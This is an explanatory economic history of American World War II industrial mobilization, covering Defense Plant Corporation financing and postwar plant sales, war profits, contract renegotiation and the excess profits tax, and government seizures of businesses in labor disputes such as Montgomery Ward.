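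| | Built by the company with a tax certificate | Built by the DPC and leased |
|---|---|---|
| Who spends the $10 million | The company | The government |
| Loss if orders stop after two years and the plant is worthless | Company $5 million, Treasury $5 million | Government $10 million |
| Who has the plant after four years | The company | The government, unless the tenant pays $7.36 million |

A tenant who thought the plant was worth $9 million would buy it, while one who thought it was worth $4 million could let the option lapse and try to negotiate a lower price. The option cost the tenant nothing, and the government bore the loss if values fell. The terms were still less generous than the offer to Curtiss-Wright, which would have given the company the plant without a purchase price. Curtiss-Wright came back in 1941 and asked for DPC financing.

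### How much the government financed, and through whom

Federal agencies authorized more than $18 billion of industrial facilities, and the Defense Plant Corporation (DPC) accounted for about half. Most of the rest came from the armed services' own budgets. According to a history in the Navy Department Library, the Navy alone made about 1,000 contracts for almost $2 billion of facilities, many of which it expected to have little use in peacetime.

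The military had more influence than the split between the DPC and the services suggests. The War and Navy Departments sponsored about 54 percent of what the DPC authorized, so officers often decided what to build even when the DPC, a civilian corporation, held the title. Aircraft, engines and parts accounted for $3.2 billion of the DPC's authorizations, more than any other industry.

In some industries, most production came from government-owned plants. DPC plants accounted for 96 percent of American synthetic rubber production, 90 percent of magnesium, 71 percent of aircraft and aircraft engines, and 58 percent of aluminum, according to American Affairs. At the end of the war, the corporation owned 10 to 12 percent of the country's industrial capacity.

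Published totals for the DPC range from under $7 billion to $11 billion, mostly because they count different things. Its actual investment in land, plants and machinery was $6.76 billion in June 1945. By December 1945 it had authorized, but not necessarily spent, $8.97 billion for plants and equipment. PBS's *Brother, Can You Spare A Billion?* says the DPC disbursed over $9 billion, but this is probably the authorized sum. The $8.97 billion also excludes $2.0 billion approved for machine tools. Together they come to about $11 billion, close to the figure that John Snyder, the DPC's former executive vice president, gave from memory in 1980.

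These differences affect estimates of the DPC's share of the expansion. American Affairs credits the DPC with about two-thirds of new capacity, but White attributes that share to the government as a whole. If total spending was $25 billion, the DPC's share was between a quarter and a little over a third.

### What ownership gave the government

A government-owned, contractor-operated plant belongs to the state, and a private company runs it under contract. Most DPC plants were leased, which left the operators fairly free to run them as they liked. Auditors found that the DPC didn't receive current reports of what these tenants produced and sold. At other DPC plants, including the synthetic rubber plants and the Geneva steelworks in Utah, companies operated for the RFC's account. Private companies also ran the government's atomic plants.

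The government was supposed to keep control of policy, but an operator with knowledge the government lacked could bargain for some of that control. Alcoa's 1941 aluminum contract is the clearest case. DPC staff had nearly finished a deal with Reynolds Metals, a maker of aluminum foil that wanted to produce the metal itself. Jesse Jones, who controlled the RFC, stopped them and negotiated with Alcoa's chairman instead. Under the terms he negotiated, Alcoa would build all 600 million pounds of new capacity and let Reynolds operate 100 million pounds of it. If demand later fell below three-quarters of Alcoa's own capacity, the government's plants would have to cut output by twice as much as Alcoa's.

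That last term would have protected Alcoa from the government's own factories after the war. Durr thought the contract probably broke antitrust law, and Interior Secretary Harold Ickes called it "about the worst contract the government has ever signed". An official in the Office of Production Management replied, in effect, that his job was to get metal and that he might not get it if he tried to reorganize the business world too. But Alcoa's contract did not produce aluminum quickly, which weakens his argument. Less than 10 percent of the new capacity was ready by Pearl Harbor, a delay American Affairs blames on Jones's slow bargaining.

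Bethlehem Steel also held out and got better terms than other steel companies. Durr resigned in October 1941. He warned that it would be fatal for the government to concede that it was weaker than any of its corporations.

### Selling the plants

Government-owned war plants would add about 25 percent to prewar capacity, by an estimate that Steinmeyer calls conservative. The Surplus Property Act of October 1944 (U.S. Congress, 1944) listed twenty objectives for disposing of these plants and all other surplus property. They included discouraging monopoly, strengthening small business, supporting employment, selling promptly and, last on the list, obtaining fair value "as nearly as possible". These aims could easily conflict. The highest bidder for a steelworks was likely to be a large steel company, and a small company might need a public loan to bid at all.

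Purchase options further limited the government's choice of buyers. The companies leasing the plants held options on roughly three-quarters of the DPC's investment. The Geneva steel plant and the aluminum, magnesium and synthetic rubber plants were among the exceptions, either because officials wanted to be free to decide what to do with them after the war or because the operator did not want to buy.

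Geneva was the DPC's largest project and cost about $190 million. U.S. Steel, which had built the plant, at first declined to lease or buy it, as TIME's *No, Thanks!* reported. But in May 1946 it bid $47.5 million and promised to spend $18.6 million on converting the plant. About $7.5 million of the price was for inventories, so the plant itself sold for roughly a fifth of its cost.

The price alone doesn't prove a giveaway, because Geneva was far from its customers on the coast, and U.S. Steel said that any buyer would need lower rail rates. The next best offer, from Colorado Fuel & Iron, was to rent the plant for $2 per ton of steel, with an option to buy it for at least $80 million (TIME, *Big Steel Bids*). At Geneva's full capacity of 1.3 million tons a year, the rent would have been $2.6 million a year and taken eighteen years to equal U.S. Steel's payment. Colorado Fuel & Iron might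 never have bought the plant, and until it did, the government would have kept the risk. Still, the Utah Education Network's *Geneva Steel Plant* puts the plant's actual value above $144 million, so U.S. Steel may have got a very good bargain.

| Plant | Buyer | Original cost | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, Utah | U.S. Steel | $190 million | $47.5 million, or 25 percent |
| South Chicago | Republic Steel, its wartime operator | $91 million | $35 million, or 38 percent |
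| Homestead, Duquesne and Braddock, Pennsylvania | A U.S. Steel subsidiary, their wartime operator | About $90 million or more | $65 million; 73 percent of cost, counting rent already paid |

The Pennsylvania facilities sold for a larger share of their cost, even though there was only one plausible buyer. The government had built them as extensions of the subsidiary's own mills, and TIME's *Big Steel Buys Again* pointed out that no other company could have used them without spending millions more. At South Chicago, Republic paid only $5 million of the price in cash.

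The government took years to dispose of the factories. By September 1947 the War Assets Administration, which had taken over the job, had received industrial property valued at about $4.6 billion, nearly all of it from the DPC, and had sold $1.6 billion worth. The RFC had earlier sold another half billion dollars' worth, some of it through the purchase options.

### Incumbents or new rivals?

In steel, the sales mostly helped companies that were already large. Attorney General Tom Clark approved the sale of Geneva to U.S. Steel because it would leave the company with only 32.7 percent of national capacity. According to TIME's *Big Steel Buys a Plum*, some of his own staff disagreed, noting that U.S. Steel and Bethlehem would together control 75 percent of the West Coast's supply. One exception was a $28 million blast furnace in Cleveland that Republic had hoped to get. The government awarded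 it to Henry Kaiser, a builder who had entered the steel business during the war.

In aluminum, by contrast, the government leased and later sold most of its plants to Alcoa's rivals, Reynolds and Kaiser, after a federal appeals court ruled in 1945 that Alcoa had an illegal monopoly. By 1950 Alcoa had only about half of American capacity.

This was possible because Alcoa had no options to buy the smelters, the smelters could run without Alcoa's own plants, and Reynolds and Kaiser had gained experience in heavy industry during the war, partly with RFC loans. The lack of an option wasn't enough by itself. No company had an option on the Geneva steel plant either, but the government would have had to support a smaller buyer there with public money, and it chose not to.

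Cain and Neumann (1981), in *Planning for Peace*, find that the disposal of government plants did not reduce concentration across industry as a whole. They also reject the idea that war makes concentration inevitable. They argue that aims such as helping small business should be pursued during the mobilization itself, when they can be met, though at a substantially higher cost. The steel sales support this view, because once the DPC had attached new furnaces to a large company's mill, a small-business clause in a 1944 law could do little for any other buyer.

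Big companies also had an advantage before the sales began. A 1946 Senate report, summarized in TIME's *Bigger Bigger*, found that the 250 largest corporations operated two-thirds of American manufacturing facilities in 1944, including $8.9 billion of usable federal plants on which they held options. Critics replied that these companies had received most of the war work because they had the tools for it. That explains why they ran the plants, but they were still the best placed to buy them.

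### Why Washington didn't keep the plants

Some reformers wanted the government to keep its factories to guarantee full employment and reduce the power of business. Steinmeyer doubts that even the most ambitious New Dealers seriously expected this. Business had opposed it from the start. Senator Robert Taft attacked the bill that allowed the DPC as a license for the government to enter any industry it liked, and investment bankers asked what would become of such plants after the emergency. An early draft of the 1940 installment contract would have barred the government from ever using its facilities commercially, and some War Department contracts did include similar clauses.

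The government also lacked people to run commercial factories. Durr had proposed leasing partly for this reason, and the problem remained after the war. A federal steelworks would have needed managers, salesmen and a pricing policy, and it would have competed with companies that paid taxes and employed voters in most states. Congress had already made "free independent private enterprise" one of the aims of disposal.

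The government kept some plants, especially where it expected to remain the main customer. Thorpe's *Appendix 3.3* shows that the Air Force and Navy still held several aircraft plants in 1950, some on standby. General Electric was leasing part of the old Wright plant near Cincinnati for its aircraft gas turbine division. Other plants were sold on terms that let the government take them back. The government kept the synthetic rubber plants longer and sold most of them to rubber, oil and chemical companies in 1955.

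### The DPC as a model today

The DPC has attracted new interest since the Trump administration began buying stakes in companies such as Intel and the rare-earths miner MP Materials in 2025. An article in American Affairs argues that the DPC succeeded because the government took the risk that a plant would become worthless and left the risks of running it to the operator. It recommends an industrial development bank partly modeled on the DPC, with standard terms and professional staff to keep politicians out of individual deals.

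The case for standard terms is good, because the DPC signed nearly 2,300 deals and its worst delays came when Jones negotiated personally with the largest companies. But Alcoa and Bethlehem could insist on special treatment because the government needed them, and a better standard contract wouldn't have changed that. The article also barely covers the sales after 1944, when the public recovered much less than it had spent on plants like Geneva.

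Sale prices leave out part of the return on the plants. Garin and Rothbaum (2020), in *Was the Arsenal of Democracy an Engine of Mobility?*, compare counties that received large government-financed plants for idiosyncratic wartime reasons with counties that had looked similar in 1930. In the counties with plants, manufacturing employment rose by 30 percent and average production wages rose by 10 percent, and both stayed higher through 2000. This is good evidence that the plants had lasting local value, though it can't show whether the same money would have done more elsewhere.

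The DPC's speed is harder to copy. Its staff could approve a factory in a day because the Army, Navy or War Production Board had already decided that the country needed it, and the government would usually buy what the factory made. A peacetime bank financing chip or magnesium plants would have to judge for itself whether anyone would buy the output at a price that covered the cost.

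## How much did American firms and shareholders earn from the war?

American corporations earned about $25 billion before tax in 1944 and $9.9 billion after tax, more than twice their after-tax profit in 1939. They paid less than half of that $9.9 billion to shareholders as dividends and kept the rest. These figures come from The New Republic's *Profits by the Billion*, a hostile account from just after the war that relied largely on Commerce Department estimates. The federal government limited profits mainly by reopening contracts to take back part of the price, and by taxing most of what a company earned above a prewar standard.

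### Fixed fees and fixed prices

A cost-plus-fixed-fee contract repays a company's allowed costs and adds a fee agreed in advance. Suppose the Army and a manufacturer expect an order of shells to cost $10 million and settle on a fee of $500,000. If the shells cost $12 million, the Army pays $12.5 million, and if they cost $9 million, it pays $9.5 million. The company earns $500,000 either way. Under a fixed-price contract for $10.5 million, the company would lose $1.5 million if the shells cost $12 million and make $1.5 million if they cost $9 million.

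Many contracts in the First World War had paid a percentage of cost, so a contractor who spent more earned more. Congress later outlawed most of them, but a percentage limit on profit creates the same temptation. After a 1934 law capped profit on naval ships at 10 percent, shipbuilders and their suppliers met to discuss how to interpret it. Senate investigators found that "the main question was how to increase costs", as Smith (1969), in *The United States Renegotiation Board*, recounts. A fixed fee removes this temptation, but it doesn't reward a company for saving money either. (The fee could also be nominal, like the one dollar DuPont took for its atomic work.)

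Officials came to prefer fixed prices because these gave companies a reason to cut costs. But nobody knew what a new weapon should cost, and a manufacturer that learned to make it cheaply could earn far more than either side had expected.

### How renegotiation worked

Two cases helped persuade Congress to act. In February 1942 the Supreme Court let Bethlehem Steel keep profits of 22 percent on ships from the First World War, because its contract gave the government no right to recover them. The Court added that Congress, not judges, had the power to pass laws against war profits. Investigators then found that Jack & Heintz, which made aircraft equipment, was giving its workers free lunches, vacations and very high pay, largely at public expense. After the publicity, the company cut $10 million from its prices on $50 million of outstanding contracts.

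The Renegotiation Act of 28 April 1942 required new contracts above $100,000 to include a clause for reopening the price. It also covered existing contracts on which the government hadn't made the final payment. Officials examined a company's costs and profits, decided how much of the profit was excessive, and asked for a refund or lower prices on future deliveries. If the company refused, they could issue an order.

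Congress rejected a fixed percentage limit on profits. Its first definition of excessive profits was circular, covering any amount "found as a result of renegotiation to represent excessive profits". Officials drew up their own list of factors, and in February 1944 Congress put a similar list into law, including efficiency, risk, the reasonableness of costs, and how much of the capital was private. A company that had cut costs in its own factory therefore had a better claim to a high profit than a wasteful one in a government plant, though no formula determined how much higher its profit could be.

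Renegotiation also reached firms that never dealt with the government. The Alexander Wool Combing Company of Massachusetts combed wool for private customers and often didn't know where the wool would end up. Officials still found $67,500 of its profits over two years excessive. The company was one of three that challenged the law in *Lichter v. United States* (1948, reproduced by Justia). The Supreme Court upheld the law and compared the recovery of profits with the draft, which placed a far heavier burden on soldiers.

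### The excess profits tax

Congress began taxing excess profits in 1940 at rates of 25 to 50 percent. It raised them to 35 to 60 percent in 1941, a flat 90 percent in 1942 and 95 percent in 1943, according to WordDisk's *Excess profits tax*. A company could choose how to calculate its normal profit, which escaped the tax:

- 95 percent of its average earnings in 1936–39, or
- a return on its invested capital, from 8 percent on the first $5 million down to 5 percent on anything above $10 million.

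A company could also exempt another $10,000, the Tax Foundation notes. In early returns for 1941, about equal numbers of companies chose each method, but those that chose past earnings had twice as much income (*The Concept of Excess Profits*). The choice favored companies that had done well before the war or already had a lot of capital, and a small firm that had grown quickly on war orders might have had neither advantage.

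The ordinary corporate rate was 40 percent, and the 1942 law limited a company's total tax to 80 percent of its net income (TIME's *New Hope for Business*). The Treasury would refund 10 percent of the excess profits tax after the war, which reduced its 95 percent rate to an effective 85.5 percent.

At that rate, a company in the top bracket gave up only 14.5 cents of after-tax profit for each extra dollar it spent on advertising, repairs or research. Reported profits may therefore understate what companies gained. General Motors' spending on maintenance rose from $69 million in 1939 to $309 million in 1943, much faster than its sales. The New Republic took this as a sign that the company was preparing for peace at the Treasury's expense, but converting factories and running them hard for years would also have raised maintenance spending.

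### From the sale to the shareholder

Suppose a company sells valves to the Navy in 1944 for a fixed price of $10 million. It expected to spend $9 million making them, but its workers get faster and it spends only $8 million. It has no other business, and its prewar earnings let it make $400,000 before the excess profits tax applies. Officials decide that $800,000 of its $2 million profit is excessive.

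| | With renegotiation | Without renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on the contract | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Excessive profit returned | $800,000 | none |
| Ordinary tax, 40 percent of $400,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| Excess profits tax | $760,000 | $1,440,000 |
| Left after tax | $280,000 | $400,000 |
| Refund after the war | $76,000 | $144,000 |
| Company's final profit | $356,000 | $544,000 |

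In the second column, the excess profits tax would have been $1,520,000 without the 80 percent limit. The company returns $800,000 but ends up only $188,000 worse off, because it would have paid most of that money in tax anyway. Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment in Cleveland, returned $3.25 million of its 1942 profits at a net cost of about $600,000, according to Mark Wilson's *Taking a Nickel Out of the Cash Register* (2010).

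If the valve company pays out half of the $280,000, its shareholders receive $140,000, or seven cents for each dollar of the original profit, and then pay personal income tax on it. Whether the company's profit is a good return depends on how much its owners have invested. The final profit of $356,000 is about 7 percent of a $5 million investment. A company that leased its plant from the government might make the same sale with $2 million and earn almost 18 percent. Most wartime arguments were about profit as a share of sales, but a company whose profit was small by that measure could still earn a very good return on equity.

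### What the government recovered

Renegotiation recovered about $11 billion on $223 billion of sales, or about $4 billion after subtracting the tax companies would have paid on the money. The true saving was probably larger, since some contractors lowered their prices voluntarily or bid more carefully because they expected a review.

Wilson also reports that renegotiation cut average profit before tax from 18.5 to 10.8 percent of sales. These averages can't cover all the business that officials reviewed, because a cut of 7.7 points on $223 billion would have recovered about $17 billion, more than they actually recovered. The averages probably cover only companies that had to give something back. In the War Department's first year of reviews, two-thirds of 1,658 companies did (TIME).

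Profits on early Navy orders were lower. A House committee asked contractors about their work from January 1940 to November 1941, and the 1,228 most important respondents reported profits of $288 million on contracts worth $3.9 billion, a little over 7 percent (TIME's *The Profiteering*). But the firms supplied these figures themselves, and fewer than half of those the committee approached replied.

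### What corporations earned and kept

Corporate profits after tax had already reached $8.5 billion in 1941, according to The New Republic. They rose to $8.7 billion in 1942 and $9.8 billion in 1943, almost the 1944 level. Most of the increase from 1939 to 1944 thus came before the United States entered the war, while the excess profits tax was still fairly low. The base year also matters, because 1939 was a poor year for business. Profits in 1944 were $3 billion, or a bit over 40 percent, higher than in the boom year of 1929, before adjusting for inflation.

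Several of the largest contractors earned much more before tax than in 1939, but not much more after it.

| Company | Operating profit, 1939 | Operating profit, wartime | Net profit, 1939 | Average net profit, 1941–44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoa | $53 million | $185 million (1943) | $37 million | $37 million |
| General Electric | $51 million | $253 million (1943) | $41 million | $50 million |
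| DuPont | $67 million | $160 million (1944) | $93 million | $75 million |

DuPont's net profit in 1939 was higher than its operating profit because it also received $35 million from its shares in General Motors. The biggest gains were at other companies, such as the railroads, whose after-tax profit rose from $93 million in 1939 to $668 million in 1944 because they carried the war's freight and troops.

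Dividends rose much less than profits. The New Republic followed 152 large corporations that paid $654 million in dividends in 1939 and an average of $671 million a year over the next five years. They seem to have kept about $1.6 billion of their profits over those five years. The magazine says they added $4.9 billion to their reserves, but it also says that dividends took 68 percent of their profits, which would make $4.9 billion their total profit.

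### What contract shares show

In the year to May 1941, six corporations held 31.3 percent of Army and Navy supply contracts, and another fifty held 43 percent (TIME). Acquisition Talk's *Is small business hurt by industrial mobilization* (2020) quotes a wartime report comparing these 56 firms with the country's 184,230 manufacturing establishments. More than 174,000 of those establishments had no direct part in the program.

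The best-known figures come from *Economic Concentration and World War II*, a Smaller War Plants Corporation report that Senator James Murray presented in 1946. It found that 100 companies received about two-thirds of the value of prime contracts between June 1940 and September 1944. In the second half of 1940 alone, 100 companies received 86.4 percent.

Neither figure measures market power, the ability to raise prices or keep out competitors. A prime contract counts in full toward the company that signed it, even if that company passed half of the work to subcontractors. Warships are also expensive, so New York Shipbuilding ranked second in 1941, ahead of General Motors. These companies also sold to a government that could reopen their prices. Alcoa and Bethlehem got their way over new plants because the government had few alternatives, and a company can have that advantage with a small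 share of all contracts.

The shares are better evidence of who gained experience, equipment and cash. Murray's report also said that 2 percent of manufacturing firms employed 62 percent of the workers, and it criticized the granting of patents to big companies for research that taxpayers had funded. Most of its data stopped in 1944, before the government canceled war orders and sold aluminum plants to Alcoa's rivals.

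### Income, wealth and influence

The top rate of personal income tax, on income above $200,000, was 88 percent in 1942 and 94 percent in 1944. In April 1942 Roosevelt asked Congress to cap after-tax income at $25,000 a year, but Congress didn't act. That October his administration imposed the limit on salaries alone, which would have left income from dividends untouched. Congress repealed the salary limit in 1943.

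Executives could still earn a great deal before tax. Charles E. Wilson of General Motors (not the General Electric president of the same name) received $459,041 in one year, and six of the country's fifteen highest-paid men worked for his company. At these tax rates, they kept only a small part of their pay.

Wealth is harder to judge from dividends, because profits a company keeps still belong to its shareholders and should eventually raise its share price. Wojciech Kopczuk and Emmanuel Saez estimated from estate tax returns that the richest 1 percent's share of wealth fell sharply over the Depression, the New Deal and the war. Rich families did not necessarily become poorer in dollars between 1940 and 1945, because their share would also fall if their fortunes grew more slowly than other people's savings.

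Executives gained influence even where neither they nor shareholders gained much spendable income. Corporations and associations outside banking and insurance held $4.3 billion of government bonds at the end of 1941 and $30 billion in September 1945. Some of this money would go to taxes and converting factories, but executives had a lot of say over the rest.

### Profiteering or confiscation?

Companies complained about profit controls. Northern Pump, a Minneapolis manufacturer, published a pamphlet in 1942 called *Dictatorship over United States Industry*, and James Lincoln took Lincoln Electric's case as far as the Supreme Court. The aircraft industry warned that taxes and renegotiation had left it in a "precarious financial condition" (Aerospace Industries Association's *Renegotiation of the Aircraft Industry*).

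Their best argument was that a manufacturer might not know until the following year how much of its profit it could keep, and that before 1944 it couldn't ask the Tax Court to reconsider the amount. The Supreme Court upheld the law but warned that such powers were "capable of gross abuse". But "confiscation" is a poor description of a system under which corporate profits after tax stayed at or above their 1941 level in every year of the war.

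The charge of profiteering fits the early contracts better than the war as a whole. Companies made very high profits on some orders, but the government then took most of the money back. Critics have a stronger case that contractors took little risk, because the public had paid for many of the plants or subsidized them through tax amortization.

Not everyone was protected. Henry Kaiser's Permanente Metals built its own magnesium plant in California with government loans and chose a process that proved expensive. *Making "Goop" Out of Lemons* (Wilson 2011) shows that the company lost heavily on the metal, partly because some officials bargained hard. It recovered by selling the Army a magnesium mixture for incendiary bombs. Dow Chemical, the cheapest producer, got at least a quarter of its wartime sales from magnesium but only about a tenth of its net income.

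Another complaint was that renegotiation didn't let companies set money aside for the return to civilian production. The tax law partly addressed this by allowing a company whose income fell far enough in 1946 to reclaim some of the excess profits tax it had already paid.

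## What happened to American owners who defied the government?

Henry Ford turned down one of the largest early war orders and suffered no penalty. In June 1940 his son Edsel, the president of Ford, agreed with William Knudsen to build 9,000 Rolls-Royce aircraft engines, 6,000 of them for Britain. Henry Ford then said he would make engines only for American defense, and Knudsen gave the work to Packard. The United States was at peace, Packard was willing, and the government wanted other things from Ford's company, which later built engines and bombers for the American forces.

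Most of the owners who later got into serious trouble had rejected rulings about unions, not orders for weapons. In such cases the government could seize the plant temporarily, but the owner kept legal title to it.

### How a seizure worked

The legal basis was uncertain at first. When Roosevelt sent the Army into an aircraft-parts company in October 1941, he cited only his general powers under the Constitution and the laws (Roosevelt (1941), in *Executive Order 8928*). Fairchild and Grossman trace the authority to the 1940 draft law, but Congress had written the relevant section for manufacturers who refused government orders, not for strikes.

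In June 1943 Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act, usually called the Smith-Connally Act, over Roosevelt's veto. It allowed the president to seize plants and mines useful to the war when a labor dispute threatened production, and banned strikes at seized plants. Its sponsors were reacting to some 1,200 strikes in the first months of the war. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*, most employers, union leaders and politicians thought the law either useless or excessive.

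A typical seizure went like this:

1. A strike stopped work, or one side rejected a ruling of the National War Labor Board. The board had members from labor, business and the public, but it couldn't enforce its decisions, so it referred the case to Roosevelt.
2. Roosevelt signed an executive order that directed a department, usually War or Navy, to take possession.
3. Officers arrived, presented the order to the managers, and put up notices and an American flag.
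4. The managers went on running the plant under the officers' supervision. Wages and working conditions stayed as they were unless the War Labor Board changed them.
5. The officers tried to stay neutral. In the tense first days they sometimes required managers to get approval before punishing anyone, because some supervisors were eager to take revenge on strikers.
6. The company usually kept its own accounts. If the government was paying the bills, Army officials advised handing the plant back at the end of a shift, presumably to keep the two sets of accounts apart.

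The order for Toledo, Ohio, in November 1944 left a lot to the managers. It covered eight companies, including the jeep maker Willys-Overland. In principle the secretary of war could operate the companies' plants as he thought necessary, use their contracts and hire anyone he liked. But *Executive Order 9496* (Roosevelt, 1944) also required him to let management "continue with its managerial functions to the maximum degree possible" and to return each plant within 60 days of deciding that production had recovered.

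*Government Seizures in Labor Disputes* (Willcox and Landis, 1948) reports that most wartime orders contained a clause like this. In many cases the company's president or another executive became the government's manager. Roosevelt left the clause out when the employer had caused the seizure by defying the War Labor Board.

### How many seizures, and against whom?

*Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) counts more than four dozen government seizures of companies over labor disputes during the war. Time's *The No-Strike Pledge* had counted 21 by the time the Army took a Minneapolis brassworks in September 1944. If the two counts are comparable, more than half of the seizures came in the last year of the war. But the totals depend on how seizures are counted, since a single order could cover eight companies in Toledo or the nation's railroads.

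Strikes caused most seizures. Willcox and Landis describe employer defiance as exceptional, and the government even more rarely seized a plant just because it was poorly managed.

| Business | Seized | Reason | Top managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American Aviation, California | June 1941 | Strike | Stayed |
| Air Associates, New Jersey | October 1941 | Company rejected a mediation board's terms | Lost their jobs, but regained control in 1942 |
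| Brewster Aeronautical, New York | April 1942 | Bad management | Lost their jobs |
| S. A. Woods, Boston | August 1942 | Company rejected a War Labor Board order | Lost control until 1945 |
| Thirteen tanneries around Salem, Massachusetts | November 1943 | Strike by a breakaway union | Stayed |
| Montgomery Ward, Chicago and elsewhere | April and December 1944 | Company rejected War Labor Board orders | Chairman lost control twice |
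| Cleveland Graphite Bronze, Ohio | September 1944 | Strike | Stayed |

The seizure of Cleveland Graphite Bronze was fairly ordinary. The company made bearings for cars and aircraft, and a strike had crippled its war work. The Army held its plants from 6 September to 11 November, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Cleveland Graphite Bronze Seizure*.

### Strikers, bad managers and a stubborn owner

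At North American Aviation, the government used seizure against striking workers, so the company's managers had little reason to object. Soldiers reopened the plant at Inglewood in June 1941, and the colonel in charge reported, "Strike broken wide open." *Army Takes Over Plant*, a press dispatch from the time, also quotes Attorney General Robert Jackson, who thought the situation was closer to an insurrection than a strike.

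Air Associates was a small business that had moved from dealing in aircraft parts to making them. Its managers kept challenging the union's right to represent the workers, even after the National Labor Relations Board certified it. Air Force officials warned that they might cancel the company's contracts, but then found they couldn't quickly get the parts elsewhere. TIME reported that 2,100 soldiers with machine guns and fixed bayonets took over the factory on 31 October 1941.

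The Army would not return the plant without new management, so the directors dismissed the president, F. Leroy Hill, and the vice president. TIME called this the first time since the defense program began that the government had removed a company's managers over a labor dispute. The Army and Navy made advance payments to the company, which was short of money. The new president signed a contract with the union on 26 December, and the Army left three days later.

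The change of managers settled the dispute, but within three months the company had fallen behind on production again. It recovered only after the old management regained control in April 1942. Managers who were stubborn with a union weren't necessarily bad at making aircraft parts.

FEE, a free-market foundation, argues that unions struck in 1941 to bring about government seizures and get managers who would do what the unions wanted. The union did get a contract at Air Associates, but the theory doesn't fit North American Aviation, where the Army broke the strike.

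Brewster Aeronautical, which built naval aircraft, was the clearest case of bad management. Its deliveries were very late, and in April 1942 the Navy took over its plants and installed new executives. Finding good managers was harder than dismissing the old ones, and Brewster's troubles continued after the Navy returned the company about a month later. Henry Kaiser took over its management in 1943, and the Navy canceled its remaining contracts in 1944.

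S. A. Woods of Boston made woodworking machinery and artillery shells. In August 1942 the War Labor Board ordered it to accept three terms, including a rule that union members had to stay in the union for the length of the contract. The company's president, Harry Dodge, refused and invited the government to test the order in court, but the board declined. The workers had not gone on strike, and the shell plant was running at full production when 200 military police arrived on the evening of 19 August.

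Dodge offered to cooperate if the Army took only the shell plant. HUB History's *When the US Army Invaded South Boston* recounts that the War Department took the rest of the factory the next morning, and the officer in charge removed Dodge that Friday. The Army had worked through the directors at Air Associates, but it could not do so at S. A. Woods because Dodge and his vice president held a controlling interest. It therefore obtained a lease through condemnation, the legal procedure for taking property for public use, and chose the Murray Company of Texas to run the plant. Murray accepted the union's terms.

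Murray stayed until August 1945, long after the Army could have bought shells more cheaply elsewhere. By then the lumber industry badly needed Woods's machinery, but Murray didn't want to make it without also making shells, which were more profitable. So the Army went on ordering shells it didn't need, partly to keep a labor settlement in place.

Dodge kept his ownership throughout but lost operating control for three years, more than almost any other American industrialist. He later sued, won $889,743.73 and ran the company until he died in 1957.

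By late 1943 the War Department was even seizing businesses that made nothing for the military. It had tried hard to avoid seizing the Salem tanneries, which were processing leather for handbags and other civilian goods. John Ohly, a War Department labor official who later wrote *Industrialists in Olive Drab*, a history of these operations, explained in a memo at the time that "the government doesn't care about the production of these plants as such". It wanted to make sure that nobody defied the War Labor Board and got away with it.

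### Montgomery Ward

Sewell Avery, the chairman of Montgomery Ward, detested unions and the New Deal. His company sold about $600 million of goods a year to some 30 million customers, many of them farmers, through catalogues and more than 600 stores. In 1942 he refused to accept the War Labor Board's contract for the Chicago warehouse unless Roosevelt personally ordered him to. Roosevelt gave the order, and Avery complied under protest. When the contract ran out, he refused to extend it, saying that the union no longer represented most of the workers. The workers went on strike on 12 April 1944.

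Avery's lawyers argued that the Smith-Connally Act didn't apply to him. The War Labor Board could rule only on disputes that might substantially interfere with the war effort, and the president could seize only places equipped for manufacturing, production or mining. Montgomery Ward mostly sold clothes, furniture and farm supplies.

Attorney General Francis Biddle disagreed in a written opinion for Roosevelt. He wrote that farmers depended on the company, that one of its divisions made aircraft parts, and that the strike might spread. Montgomery Ward had also told the War Production Board that it was essential to the war when it sought priority ratings, and had received tens of thousands of them. This was embarrassing for Avery, but it didn't settle whether a mail-order warehouse was a place of "production" under the act, and Biddle didn't look closely at the act's wording. He added that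 the president could act under the Constitution anyway, because a modern war effort depended on a stable civilian economy.

Roosevelt gave the job to the Commerce Department on 25 April. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had objected to having soldiers work as shop assistants, but the officials still needed soldiers to get into the building. On 27 April Avery refused to leave his office, and Biddle told two soldiers to carry him out. "You New Dealer!" Avery shouted at Biddle. Newspapers across the country printed a photograph of the soldiers carrying the nearly 70-year-old chairman with his arms folded.

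Much of the business at headquarters went on as usual. Time reported that all but the very top executives sat in their offices and initialed memos. Notices forbade them to dismiss anyone without the government's approval, and one executive who tore down a notice went to jail. Avery continued to manage most of the company by telephone.

The union won a new election at Avery's warehouse, and the government left less than two weeks after it had arrived. About 60 percent of Americans thought the seizure had been a mistake, according to a Gallup poll published on 6 May. Both houses of Congress investigated the seizure, and a Democratic senator asked whether Biddle wanted to be "an American Himmler".

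He still refused to renew the old contract. In December 1944 workers struck at his stores around Detroit, and officials feared that workers in nearby war plants would join them. This time Roosevelt sent in the Army. The War Department objected again, but its case was weaker because the Commerce Department had performed poorly in the spring. On 28 December Army officers took over company properties in nine cities.

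The Army was more thorough. When company officials refused to hand over the books, officers found the records themselves. They dismissed store managers and senior supervisors and took over more properties the business needed. Nobody carried Avery out, and he came to work every day, but Time's *The Army's Here Again* called him "an executive with no work to do".

The government sued the same day to have the seizure declared legal. According to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), the company owned three factories, and Roosevelt's December order covered none of them. The one that made aircraft parts had been under government control since May. The government therefore had to defend the seizure of shops, warehouses and offices, and the judge ruled that neither the statute nor the Constitution authorized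 it. He let the Army stay during the appeal, but the Army did little to carry out the War Labor Board's orders while the case was undecided.

In June 1945 a divided appeals court reversed the decision. The majority held that "production" included handling and transporting goods, so it didn't need to rule on Biddle's constitutional argument. By October most of the union's demands were in effect. The government returned the properties at 11:59 p.m. on 18 October, the day before its response was due at the Supreme Court. In November the Court set aside the appeals court's judgment and ordered the case dismissed as moot, because there was no longer a live dispute to decide.

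### What the government owed the owner

The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. But it was often hard to say what the owner of a seized plant had lost. If the workers were on strike, the plant would have stood idle without the seizure. Willcox and Landis report that owners usually kept any profit earned during a wartime seizure, while the government bore any loss.

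They thought this was unfair to workers who had lost the right to strike, and that it gave owners little reason to settle. They proposed instead that the state keep the profits and pay the owner for what it had taken. They pointed to a 1947 case in which Virginia's highest court awarded the owner of a seized ferry a fair rent. The rent would be low, because a ferry whose crew was on strike couldn't earn much.

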